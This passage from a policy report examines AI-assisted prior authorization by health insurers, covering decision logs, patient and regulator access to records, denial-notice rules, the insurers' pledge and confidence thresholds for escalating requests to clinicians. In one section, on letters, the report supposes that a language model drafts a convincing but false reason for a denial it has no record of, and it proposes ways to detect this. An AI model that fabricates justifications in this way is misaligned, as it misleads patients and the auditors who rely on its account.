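If someone changed "opens no source pages" to "opens pages 27–29", the code for that entry would no longer match, and neither would any code after it. The insurer could still recompute the whole chain. To prevent this, it has to regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service. Staff then make corrections by adding new entries, not by replacing existing ones. These measures don't ensure that entries are accurate when they are made. If the software logs a page as opened when it only flashed past on the screen, the chain will preserve that error.

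Records also have to outlast the dispute. Under the federal rules for most private coverage, a patient has 180 days to file an internal appeal, the insurer can take 30 days to decide an appeal about care not yet given, and the patient then has four months to request an external review. That adds up to about eleven months, so the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be too short.

Medicare Advantage plans must keep their records for ten years, and Medicaid managed care plans must keep appeal records just as long. The Medicaid regulation, 42 CFR 438.416, requires only six items in each appeal record: the patient's name, the reason for the appeal, the result, and the dates of receipt, review and resolution. It does not require a record of what the software did, and it does not cover the many denials that nobody appeals. Even with a log of what the software did, an insurer may be unable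 to rerun a decision, because it also needs the old version of the model, which an outside vendor may have withdrawn.

A complete record duplicates sensitive medical facts and tracks an employee's work minute by minute. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally requires insurers to limit their use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary. An insurer can keep the medical pages in its claims system and put only page references and hashes in the log. Analysts can then work with coded fields, and the insurer can delete the pages when the retention period ends without breaking the log's hash chain. Some state laws also restrict reuse. KFF cites a Maryland law that bars reviewers from using patient data beyond its intended purpose, which might rule out training a new model on the logs.

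Once patients have the file, they may upload it to AI tools, including some that write appeals. KFF warns that HIPAA may not protect medical information uploaded to these tools.

### Who may read the record

Patients can obtain the record through the claim file. The Department of Labor's claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, entitles a person whose employer plan denied a claim to free copies of everything "relevant" to the claim. That includes anything the plan relied on and anything submitted, considered or generated in the course of the decision. Read literally, this covers the man's extracted facts and his 41% score. An insurer might argue that a list of opened pages is a usage log and not part of the claim file.

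This right matters most in self-funded plans, where state AI laws probably don't apply. The Affordable Care Act extended similar appeal rules to other private coverage, and Medicaid managed care plans must give patients their case file free in time for an appeal. But a right to copies does not require an insurer to create a record, so if the software never logged which pages the physician opened, the patient can't learn that from the file.

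Regulators can ask for more than patients can, but they may not use that power to reexamine decisions. Every state must hire outside organizations to review its Medicaid managed care plans, but MACPAC found that federal guidance does not require these reviewers to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate.

Courts are the last to read the log. When a patient sues an employer plan over a denial, the judge usually considers only the administrative record, which is the material the plan had when it made its final decision. A patient who wants a judge to see the log should therefore request it during the internal appeal and submit it as evidence. Lawsuits can also force insurers to hand over internal records, though this takes years.

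Delegation complicates all of these routes. If a company like eviCore ran the software and employed the physician, the insurer may hold only the result. The insurer would need a contract that gives it access to the rest of the record.

### The NAIC's bulletin and evaluation tool

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that covers every kind of insurance. States can issue it as guidance under existing insurance laws. At least 25 had done so by April 2026, according to KFF, and Recamara, in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, put the number at nearly 30 in July. Under the bulletin, insurers should adopt written policies on their use of AI and controls against harmful outcomes. According to KFF's summary, regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed and uses a system, what results it produces, and for information on validation,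 testing and audits.

The NAIC then wrote a standard questionnaire for examiners, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which it later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes uses ranging from examinations of insurers' conduct and finances to more general inquiries.

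The draft of late August has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts an insurer's AI systems by activity, with a separate row for utilization review and prior authorization, and requests an inventory of models.
- Exhibit B covers governance, including whether a human takes part, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system.
- Exhibit C asks for each high-risk model's version, purpose, vendor, limits and last test date. The insurer itself decides which models are high-risk.
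- Exhibit D asks where the models' data came from.

Regulators can choose which parts to use. An examiner with full answers to all four exhibits would know that the man's insurer runs model version 4.2 and when the insurer last tested it. The examiner would not learn about page 28, because none of the exhibits includes a request for the records of individual decisions. The closest is the question about how a company finds errors, which an examiner could follow up by requesting a sample of case files.

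The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, wanted the questionnaire to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. Minutes published by the NAIC (2026) show that regulators refused in December 2025 because such software still influences human decisions. The questionnaire therefore still covers health insurers' approve-or-refer software. Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint, that the NAIC's work on AI was "devoid of any guidance" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *Switching Sides*).

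By the end of August, the NAIC had released results about the questionnaire but no findings about insurers. The staff's summary of changes made to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* after feedback from the pilot lists an explicit request for the model inventory, a new question about explainability, and an instruction to cite the document and page where a policy appears. The citation instruction could prove useful. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers mostly describe their oversight to him in conversation, usually by saying that a human is in the loop, and that he had seen little of it in writing.

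The NAIC planned to consider a final version in November. In early December Connecticut, one of the pilot states, proposed its own requirements. They include ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims and a way to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### Trade secrets and black boxes

Patient advocates told MACPAC that insurers and review companies often cite intellectual property when they refuse to let anyone examine their tools. The companies have a real interest in secrecy, because a competitor could copy a model, and a doctor's office that knew which phrases raise the score could put them in every request.

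Most of the man's record raises no such problem. He needs to know which pages the software read, what it took from them and which rule he failed to meet, none of which requires showing him source code. The prompt is a harder case. An insurer could reasonably keep private an instruction about how to format the summary, but an instruction to ignore home exercise unless a therapist supervised it is a coverage criterion, whatever the insurer calls it, and patients should be able to see it.

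A regulator can inspect the truly secret parts of the tool in confidence. The NAIC's draft says states will keep insurers' answers confidential as far as their laws allow, and Patrick and Adamala propose giving outside auditors access to materials from insurers and model developers. Confidential inspection does little for an individual patient, who still can't see the evidence, and it depends on regulators having enough staff. Some states told MACPAC they lack the time and resources to monitor automation at all.

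Insurers may also lack the information they are expected to show. When the NAIC was drafting its bulletin, the Insured Retirement Institute, another trade group, objected to its expectations for contracts with outside AI vendors. Imsirovic likewise said that it can be hard to obtain the right to test a vendor's system and to get notice of important updates. The difficulty is real, but an insurer that cannot get these terms could choose another vendor, whereas a patient has no say in the contract.

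Auditors can review a model's decisions as they have always reviewed human ones, by comparing the facts, the criteria and the result. One state official told MACPAC that AI is not auditable in the way traditional prior authorization is, because nobody can follow how a complex model reaches its output. This black box objection is only partly right, since nobody can directly observe a physician's reasoning either.

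Auditors can also test the model in a way they could never test a physician, by running it on hundreds of files that a panel of doctors has already decided, counting the errors, and checking whether they fall more heavily on some groups of patients. None of this requires access to the model's internal workings. But the man cannot learn from a low error rate whether his own denial was one of the errors, so he still needs the record of his case. Somebody also has to run the tests, and Recamara reports that nearly a third of health insurers in the NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias.

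### Why a log of steps is not a log of causes

Even if every entry in the man's record is accurate, the record shows only that the software missed a note and a physician then denied the request. The physician might have denied it even if the software had found the note, perhaps because nine visits seemed too few.

An insurer can test the software's part in a decision by rerunning the case with the same model, prompt and settings, changing only page 28 to readable text. If the predicted chance of approval rises from 41% to 97%, the unread page kept the request from automatic approval. If it rises only to 52%, something else was also holding the score down. If-then rules are easier to test, since the log can record which rule failed and anyone can work through it by hand. A language model may produce different outputs from the same file, so the insurer would have to run both versions of the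 file many times and compare the results. It could also log the model's written reasoning, but that is another output and may not faithfully explain the first.

An insurer cannot rerun a physician's decision to find out the reason for it. If it asked weeks later, the physician would be relying on memory and would already know that the appeal had succeeded. The insurer could hide the software's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases and compare their denial rate with the usual one. This would show how strongly the recommendation influences reviewers as a group, but not why one physician made the decision on March 4.

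## Plain-language justifications: what a denial notice must explain

The man whose fax had three unreadable pages would not normally see the insurer's log, only a letter with a one-sentence reason: "No physical therapy or supervised exercise documented." He would have to use that sentence to decide whether to appeal and what to send. Federal law sets minimum content for such letters, depending on the type of coverage. The newest federal duty is to inform the doctor rather than the patient.

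### Who receives the reason, and how much of it

Employer plans have the most detailed rules. The Labor Department's claims regulation (eCFR, *Claims procedure*, July 2026 text) requires a denial notice to give the specific reasons and the plan provision behind them. The notice must also describe any further information the patient needs to supply and why the plan needs it, and explain how to appeal. The plan must write all of this "in a manner calculated to be understood by the claimant".

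The regulation requires less explanation when the dispute is about medical necessity. A plan that relied on an internal guideline can either state it or offer a free copy on request. Likewise, it can either explain its clinical judgment about the patient or offer to do so. The employer plan described in Boston University's *Notice of Claim Decision* provides both on request. Regulations under the Affordable Care Act later required most private plans to give the meaning of any denial code and describe the standard they used. That helps, but an insurer could still describe the six-week rule as "conservative treatment required" and leave the man to ask for the details.

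The same regulation is stricter about disability benefits. A disability plan must supply its internal criteria outright or state that it has none, and it must explain why it disagreed with the claimant's own doctors. A worker denied disability pay is therefore entitled to a fuller explanation than one denied surgery. When software has already matched a request to a criterion, a health insurer could enclose that criterion at almost no cost, so the much larger number of health claims and the cost of individual explanations are a weak excuse for leaving it out.

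| Rule | Who gets the reason | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plans, 29 CFR 2560.503-1 | Patient | Specific reasons, plan provision, missing information |
| Medicare Advantage, 42 CFR 422.568 | Patient | Specific reasons, in readable language that CMS has approved |
| Medicaid managed care, 42 CFR 438.404 | Patient | The reasons, and the right to free copies of the criteria and the file |
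| Fee-for-service Medicaid, 42 CFR 431.210 | Patient | A clear statement of specific reasons and the regulation behind them |
| CMS interoperability rule of 2024 | Doctor | A specific reason for the denial |

Since January 2026, CMS's interoperability rule has required the plans it covers to give doctors a specific reason for a denial. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. It also covers marketplace plans in the 30 states that use HealthCare.gov, but not employer plans or plans on state-run marketplaces, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. Informing the doctor makes sense because the doctor's office usually has the missing document, but a busy office may not pass the reason on to the patient whose scan was denied.

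From January 2027, the same rule requires these plans to let patients see prior authorization decisions, including the reason for a denial, through an app of their choice. Plans must also open electronic connections for doctors' requests by then. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported in mid-November that most insurers were struggling to connect their computer systems in time.

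The rule does not cover prescription drugs. CMS proposed in 2026 to extend many of the rule's requirements to them, but this was still a proposal when MACPAC reported to Congress in June. Doctors therefore could not yet rely on the new duty when an insurer refused to cover a drug they had prescribed.

How the insurer classifies the reason for a denial also matters because, as the Commonwealth Fund notes, federal rules restrict external review to denials about medical necessity. If the man's insurer had called his request "incomplete", he might have had no right to an outside review, even though the problem, a missing therapy note, would have been the same.

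### Five versions of one denial

A "specific reason" can range from a stock phrase to a page of findings. The table shows five versions of the man's denial.

| What the insurer explains | Text of the letter | What the man can do |
|---|---|---|
| A code | "Code 412: Not medically necessary. See your benefit booklet." | Request his file, or appeal without knowing what is in dispute |
| The criterion | "We cover this MRI if at least six weeks of treatment have failed in the last six months. The treatment must include an active part, such as physical therapy." | See that he met the rule, but not why the insurer disagrees |
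| The missing fact | "We found no record of physical therapy or supervised exercise." | Get a note from his therapist and appeal |
| The evidence | "We read 31 of the 34 pages your doctor faxed on March 3. We could not read pages 27–29. The other pages show eight weeks of naproxen but no physical therapy." | Ask his doctor's office what was on those three pages |
| What would change the result | "We will approve the scan if you send a record of at least six weeks of physical therapy since early September that did not help." | Send that record and hold the insurer to its word |

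The U.S. Department of Labor's complaint in *Su v. UMR, Inc* (2023) alleges that a plan administrator sent patients denial letters containing little more than a code and a stock sentence.

The man's actual letter gave the missing fact, which was enough for him to win, but his approval came 23 days after the denial. If the insurer had listed the pages it read, his doctor's office could have resolved the problem with a phone call.

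None of the health insurance rules in the first table requires the notice to list the evidence, though such a list can be provided at scale. Under 38 U.S.C. 5104, the Department of Veterans Affairs must summarize the evidence it considered when it decides a claim for benefits. It must also list its findings in the veteran's favor and identify which elements of a rejected claim the veteran failed to establish.

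Citing a criterion is of limited use if the insurer leaves out the relevant number, such as a limit on visits. Commonwealth Fund researchers spoke to John, who was in his early sixties and had surgery on both shoulders, a year apart. His insurer covered all of his physical therapy after the first operation but refused it after the second. John recalled the insurer's explanation as "You've had enough." He planned to have his therapist resubmit the request and "see if they can reword it". With no stated visit limit or test of progress, rewording the request was about all he could think to do.

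The most useful explanation is usually what would change the result, and the employer-plan rule on missing information is already a step in this direction. Such an explanation can mislead, however. If the physician would also reject nine therapy visits as too few, the man would be acting on a false promise of approval. Insurers may also worry that they are teaching doctors what to write, but this seems overstated where the criteria are already public, as Evolent's are, because a dishonest office could copy the right phrases from them.

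Sometimes no document would reverse a denial, for instance when the plan considers the treatment experimental. The insurer should then tell the patient this and name what it would cover instead. The American Medical Association complains in *Prior Authorization* that denial letters often give neither a justification nor an alternative treatment, which leaves doctors to guess.

An insurer can also ask for the missing document before denying a request. The claims regulation lets an employer plan that lacks necessary information extend its 15-day deadline once, by up to 15 days. The plan must describe exactly what it needs and give the patient at least 45 days to send it. In urgent cases, it must ask within 24 hours and allow at least 48 hours for a reply. For the many denials caused by paperwork problems, a good request for information would help patients more than a good denial letter. But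 if the insurer overlooked a page it already had, the request won't help unless it also lists what the insurer received.

### How readable the notices are

Readability scores are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the least informative. The most common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

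A denial letter that reads "We cannot pay for your scan. You do not need it." has 11 words, two sentences and 12 syllables, so it scores below a first-grade reading level. "We found no record that you had physical therapy or supervised exercise for at least six weeks since September" has 19 words in one sentence and 30 syllables. It scores at grade 10.5, above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that the Social Security Administration sets for its own notices in *What is Readability?*. The first letter is easier to read but gives the patient no specific reason to respond to. An insurer could shorten the second, but the term "physical therapy" would still raise its grade level.

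*86% of Payers Fail to Deliver Readable Medicare Communications* (Wolf, 2019) reports that more than 86% of the insurers scored by the text-analysis company VisibleThread published Medicare materials that fell short of the federal plain-language guidelines. The article describes plain language as sixth-grade level or below. The lowest-scoring insurer wrote at a grade level of 10.6, as HealthPayerIntelligence reported. These figures are old and come from a company with a commercial interest in finding bad prose. They also cover insurers' Medicare communications in general, so they are at best weak evidence about denial letters.

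Surveys come closer to measuring whether patients understand their denials. The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64 between July and October 2025, and 21% reported that an insurer had refused to cover recommended care for them or a family member in the past year. Only about half of them appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, and many doubted they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact.

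Employer plans already have to explain the right to appeal and how to use it. Either some plans are leaving this out or patients are not taking it in. The survey results can't show which, because they cover people's experiences but not the contents of their letters. In eight online focus groups with 45 people, participants wanted clear reasons for a refusal, particularly when a doctor had ordered the test. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, was trying to find out why their insurer would not pay for genetic testing. He said that if you ask eight people the same question, "You get eight completely different answers."

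A more direct test would be to give patients real denial letters and ask them what the insurer thinks is missing and what they would send in response. A state regulator could do this with a few dozen people and would learn more than it would from the letters' grade level.

### Simple, complete and faithful

A denial letter short enough to read will leave out some details. If the insurer omits the MRI rule's exception for new leg weakness, a patient with a weak ankle may spend six weeks in therapy when he could have had the scan at once. But listing every exception makes the sentence about the missing therapy note hard to find in a page of medical terms.

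A denial notice should give the reason, the evidence and the remedy on the first page, with the full criteria enclosed behind it. The employer-plan rule allows plans to leave out the criteria unless the patient knows enough to request them. This is worse, because people who are unsure whom to contact will often not make the request.

Writing a letter that is both readable and faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the decision, is harder. "No physical therapy or supervised exercise documented" is readable but false, because the note was on page 28. A faithful sentence would be "Our software could not read three pages, and nobody looked at them." Few insurers would volunteer that, and a notice rule alone will not make them disclose it if nobody can compare the notice with the log.

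Even an honest insurer has to choose which part of the process to explain. To answer the denial, the man needs to know the physician's reason for it and what material the physician saw. Telling him his 41% score would be accurate but would not help him do this. The score belongs in the file for anyone who wants to challenge the system as a whole.

Language models worsen this problem in one respect and ease it in another. Mello and colleagues found that vendors sell insurers tools that generate correspondence along with recommendations. They also think AI could help insurers write clearer benefit statements and more specific reasons for denials. They are surely right about the wording, since a model can cut jargon or translate a letter into Vietnamese in seconds.

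But a model can also write a convincing reason for a decision when it has no record of the actual reason. Suppose the physician did see the therapy note, thought nine visits were too few, and recorded only "criteria not met". A model asked to draft the letter might search the summary for a gap and write that the man had no therapy on record. He would appeal by sending the note, and the insurer would uphold the denial because nine visits were too few. The Affordable Care Act's rules for private plans require an insurer to disclose a new rationale before its final decision and leave time for a reply, but the man would still have used his first appeal to answer a reason that played no part in the original decision.

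Insurers can reduce this risk by having the physician first record the failed rule and the relevant pages, then using the model only to reword that entry. To test the finished letters, they can give a sample to someone who has seen nothing else about the cases and ask which rule each request failed. An auditor then checks the answers against the physician's entries. Frequent mismatches would show that the letters do not give the real reasons.

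Outsiders would have trouble catching such errors now because they often don't know that the insurer used a model. Mello and colleagues report from the NAIC's survey that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025 two trade groups, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, announced six voluntary commitments on prior authorization, with the Trump administration's backing. About 60 insurers had signed by June 2026. Two of the commitments, on explanations and clinician review, directly concern denials.

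AHIP's *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization* promised "clear, easy-to-understand explanations" of decisions. The exact terms, which the trade groups showed to state regulators in NAIC's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), are narrower. From January 1, 2026, insurers were to explain denials in commercial and marketplace plans in "clear and personalized language", with next steps and appeal options. Medicare Advantage plans promised only to work with CMS to improve the notices they already have to send. The insurers made no specific promise about Medicaid notices but said they would explore regulatory changes that might let them expand the commitment.

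Even so, "personalized" would be a demanding standard if enforced, since a stock phrase about medical necessity would not meet it. The commitment also covers self-funded employer plans, which state AI laws mostly cannot regulate.

Under the commitment on clinicians, a licensed and qualified clinician will review every denial based on medical necessity, for all types of coverage. The trade groups' slide lists this under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", but the commitment does not mention AI or specify what the clinician must read during the "review". According to the slide, the commitment "reflects existing practices", so it was unlikely to change much.

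Insurers have pledged to explain their decisions clearly, but the Affordable Care Act already required them to, as Sausser and Rayasam (2026) noted in KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*. National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* adds that insurers made similar promises in 2018 and 2023, and that nothing obliges them to disclose who decides a request. The pledge could still be worth having if insurers had been ignoring the law, but they would need to show that their letters had changed.

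In April 2026, insurance trade groups reported that insurers had cut prior authorizations by 11%, or 6.5 million requests. The report, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care*, also said that insurers now use "clear, consumer-friendly language" in their decisions, but it gave no figure for this. The groups could have counted how many denial letters state the criterion, or published a few before-and-after examples with the names removed.

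Mike Gartner, whose organization helps patients overturn denials, told KFF Health News in July that insurers still regularly fail to explain why they denied care and often contradict themselves. He sees the cases that went wrong, so his account does not establish how common these failures are. The public has no better source, because the "public dashboards" that CMS administrator Mehmet Oz foreshadowed in 2025 did not exist a year later. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reported that Oz had acknowledged at the pledge's launch that it "is not a mandate". Healthcare Dive wrote in April that administration officials said they were tracking compliance closely and were open to regulation if insurers fell short.

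Five employers, including Amazon, Google and Meta, joined the pledge in October 2026 and agreed to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026). These employers can require changes to denial letters in their contracts with the insurers that run their plans, which gives them more direct leverage than most state regulators have.

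The next commitments may reduce the need for explanations. From January 2027, participating insurers will begin using common documentation standards for electronic requests covering 66 services, including MRIs. AHIP's policy chief said in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (Thornton, 2026) that the standards should help insurers receive complete information. Before sending a request, a doctor would then know which documents the insurer expects. Each insurer will still set its own coverage criteria, so one could approve a complete request that another would deny.

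Insurers also aim to answer at least 80% of certain electronic requests in real time in 2027. The commitment as written applies this figure only to approvals for which the doctor has submitted all the necessary documents, so it does not cover requests that the insurer denies.

An electronic request might have kept the therapy note for the man with back pain from arriving as an unreadable fax page. But a senior CMS official said that when the pledge began, more than half of all prior authorizations still went through on paper, by phone or by fax. Eight of the original signers had not joined the technology update when AHIP announced it in April 2026, though one of them, EmblemHealth, later said it would.

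## Escalation triggers: when a case must go to a clinician

An escalation trigger can prevent a wrong denial by sending the request to a qualified person before the insurer decides, whereas a clear denial letter helps patients only afterward. The table groups triggers by what sets them off. An insurer will usually need several, because each misses cases that another would catch.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Example | Main weakness |
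|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Software or staff would deny the request | A nurse finds no qualifying treatment and refers an MRI request to a physician | The physician may simply agree |
| Confidence | The software's score is below a threshold | A request scores 91% against a threshold of 95% | The score may be wrong |
| Evidence | The file is incomplete or contradicts itself | Three pages of a fax are unreadable | A physician can't supply a missing page |
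| Stakes | An error or delay would be costly | The patient has new leg weakness | Doctors have a reason to call every request urgent |
| Request | The patient or doctor asks for a person | The doctor calls the insurer's physician | Many patients never ask |
| Pattern | Totals across many cases change | Denials of one service rise by 20% in a year | It comes too late for most of the patients affected |

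Most state laws on AI in coverage decisions rely on the outcome trigger. Maryland's law is unusually specific about who may deny a request. According to Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a set of slides from the state's insurance regulator, only a physician, or a panel with at least one physician, may do so. The reviewers must be board certified or board eligible in the relevant specialty and know the treatment from clinical experience.

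Vendors can build in this trigger by giving their software no way to deny. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, describe a product that recommends either approval or escalation. A false approval costs the insurer money, while an unnecessary escalation makes the patient wait for a reviewer, who may wrongly deny a valid request. Maryland also prohibits software from delaying care, which an unnecessary escalation arguably does. A regulator who read the law that strictly would make it hard to use approve-or-refer software at all.

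For the man with back pain, the outcome trigger worked as designed, but neither the nurse nor the physician opened the unread pages of his fax. An evidence trigger would have sent someone the file with an instruction to read pages 27–29.

Patients and doctors can also force a review. Under the Labor Department's claims regulation, an employer plan must treat a request as urgent if a physician who knows the patient's condition says it is. When a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, the plan must consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision. These protections apply only when someone invokes them, and many patients never appeal.

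### Setting a confidence threshold

An insurer that approves requests automatically has to decide how sure the software must be. Let *p* be the probability that a request meets the coverage criteria, *a* the cost of a wrong approval and *r* the cost of having a person review the request. Automatic approval costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, because the insurer loses *a* only when the approval is wrong. It is cheaper than review when

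(1 − *p*)*a* < *r*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *r*/*a*

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour, so *r* is $50, and a wrong approval costs $1,000. The threshold is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. If the software approves a request with a 97% chance of meeting the criteria, the expected cost is $30, which is less than the $50 cost of review. At 90%, the expected cost is $100, so a physician should review the request. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes the expected cost if the probabilities are accurate and both costs are known and fixed.

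A single threshold for all services makes little sense under this formula, which sets the threshold at 99.75% for a $20,000 operation but only 50% for a $100 blood test. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates hospital care, likewise treats a cutoff of 0.9 as a cautious starting value, to be adjusted for the task and the level of risk.

Regulators can also use the formula to question a threshold like the one on eviCore's "dial". If an insurer's threshold is far above 1 − *r*/*a*, the additional reviews cost more than the wrong approvals they prevent. The insurer might have a good explanation, such as doctors sending more doubtful requests once they learn that the software is lenient. The insurer might also be saving money because reviewers deny some valid requests. A regulator could ask for the figures behind the threshold and the results of the additional reviews.

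### When 95% really means 85%

The calculation depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. Suppose the software approves 1,000 requests, each with a score of 0.95, but only 850 of them meet the criteria. The insurer expects 50 wrong approvals and gets 150. Those wrong approvals cost $150,000, while reviewing all 1,000 requests would have cost $50,000.

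DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the scores moves the threshold by the same amount. If the software overstates every probability by ten percentage points, an insurer that sets the threshold at 95% is approving requests with a true probability as low as 85%. Raising the threshold can't fix this, since even a score of 100% would mean a true probability of 90%. The insurer would have to recalibrate the scores or review every request.

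Biases of this size are common in language models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but under individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high. An insurer's model could be overconfident about spine surgery and underconfident about sleep studies, so the insurer has to check calibration for each service.

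The models also differed in how readily they escalated. One became more likely to act than to escalate once its accuracy reached about 53%, while others would have escalated most cases however accurate they were. None of the tasks was medical, and stronger models have since been released. Even so, an insurer would be unwise to let a model decide when to escalate if ordinary code can compare the score with a fixed threshold.

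Confidence scores may also be too coarse for a threshold to work. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small model rated its confidence in its diagnoses of 551 acute-care patients. More than 60% of the ratings were 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted to accept the half of the diagnoses with the highest scores would have to choose among tied cases at random.

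### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the insurer's costs and assumes that reviewers are always right. A fuller version includes *d*, the cost to the patient of waiting for a review. It also includes the chance *e* that a reviewer denies a valid request, the harm *h* that this causes, and the share *c* of invalid requests that reviewers actually catch. Automatic approval is then better when

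(1 − *p*)*ca* < *r* + *d* + *peh*

Suppose waiting costs the patient $30, reviewers wrongly deny 2% of valid requests at a harm of $2,000 each, and they catch 80% of invalid ones. With the same $50 and $1,000 as before, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.86. The figures are invented, but delay, wrongful denials and missed invalid requests always lower the threshold, so an insurer that ignores all three sends too many patients to review. The main reason for a higher threshold is that some wrong approvals, such as unnecessary surgery, hurt the patient as well as the insurer, which raises *a*.

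Who chooses the escalation threshold matters because an insurer pays for a wrong approval but bears little of the harm when a patient waits. Insurers now generally choose it themselves. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about letting AI prescribe drugs, asks who should have primary responsibility for that choice, with options including the AI company, a regulator, an independent clinical board and the reviewing clinician.

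### Missing evidence

A confidence trigger can fail when evidence is missing, because software may assign high confidence to a conclusion drawn from an incomplete file. Running the software again doesn't help much. If the insurer had processed the man's 31 readable pages five times, the software would probably have reported "none found" each time.

Qiu and colleagues tested a trigger aimed at this problem. They asked the model whether the findings collected so far were sufficient for a diagnosis, but hid its earlier diagnosis and reasoning so that a plausible story couldn't inflate the score. The model correctly diagnosed 84% of all 551 patients and 98.9% of the half with the highest scores. The method could not guarantee the target of 95% accuracy for a set of cases from many specialties or for records without imaging, so every case in those groups had to go to a clinician.

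An insurer could adapt this by having software check whether a file contains enough information to apply the six-week rule before checking whether the patient meets it. A physician can interpret an ambiguous note, but if the doctor's office never sent an exercise plan, the insurer should ask the office for it.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can make this distinction. They made 200 test cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each. For each case, three models chose whether to diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

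Checking a request against written criteria is less open-ended than diagnosis, so coverage software may do better than diagnostic software. But if an insurer lets a model decide whether a patient's request goes to a physician or back to the doctor's office, the outcome could depend on which vendor the insurer hired. Written rules would be more predictable. An insurer could specify that the software requests a missing exercise plan and sends two notes with conflicting dates to a nurse.

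### The risk that a diagnosis code hides

Software can also apply a rule correctly, with complete confidence, to a request that leaves out the most important fact. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, illustrate this with a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort. The doctor wants a CT scan of the blood vessels to rule out dangerous causes. An AI tool lists five possible causes:

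| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or chest wall pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Blocked heart artery | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.57%** |

Suppose the insurer covers the scan if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. The patient's risk is 5.57%, so the insurer should approve the scan. But the diagnosis code on the request form is for reflux, the most likely diagnosis. A rule that reads only the code assigns the patient a risk of 0.1% and denies the scan. A confidence trigger would not catch this error, because the software read the code correctly.

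Sending part of the list can be just as bad. If the office codes only reflux and muscle pain, and the software rescales those two probabilities to add up to 100%, the calculated risk is again 0.1%. Humpherys and Jones recommend also reporting the total probability of the causes left off the list. If the insurer knows that the unlisted causes have a total probability of 30% and carry risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%. Even the lower figure justifies the scan. They also warn against rules that approve a test only if a serious diagnosis is more likely than not. Here the serious causes add up to 30%, so such a rule would deny a scan meant to find them.

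The arithmetic is sound, but it requires inputs that few requests contain today. Doctors rarely put percentages on their diagnoses, and an office could inflate them to get approval. The table of risks also has to suit the patient, since a torn aorta may be more dangerous at 85 than at 50. It would be simpler to add a field to the form for conditions the doctor wants to rule out. If the doctor entered "aortic dissection" (a torn aorta), the request would go to a physician whatever its diagnosis code.

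### Auditing rules instead of single cases

Clinicians can't study every request that software approves or refers, but they may be able to study the rules it uses. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tried this with donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* In the United States, organ agencies normally offer a kidney to patients in waiting-list order, but can depart from it if they fear nobody will accept the kidney in time. The researchers trained software on past offers to predict which kidneys would be hard to place.

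Their system uses two models made of readable rules, such as "low creatinine and little scarring". Each rule has a range for the probability that someone will accept the kidney within 100 offers. A rule may settle a case only if its whole range is above or below the threshold. For an insurer with a threshold of 95%, a range of 96–99% would mean approval, while 91–98% would mean review by a clinician.

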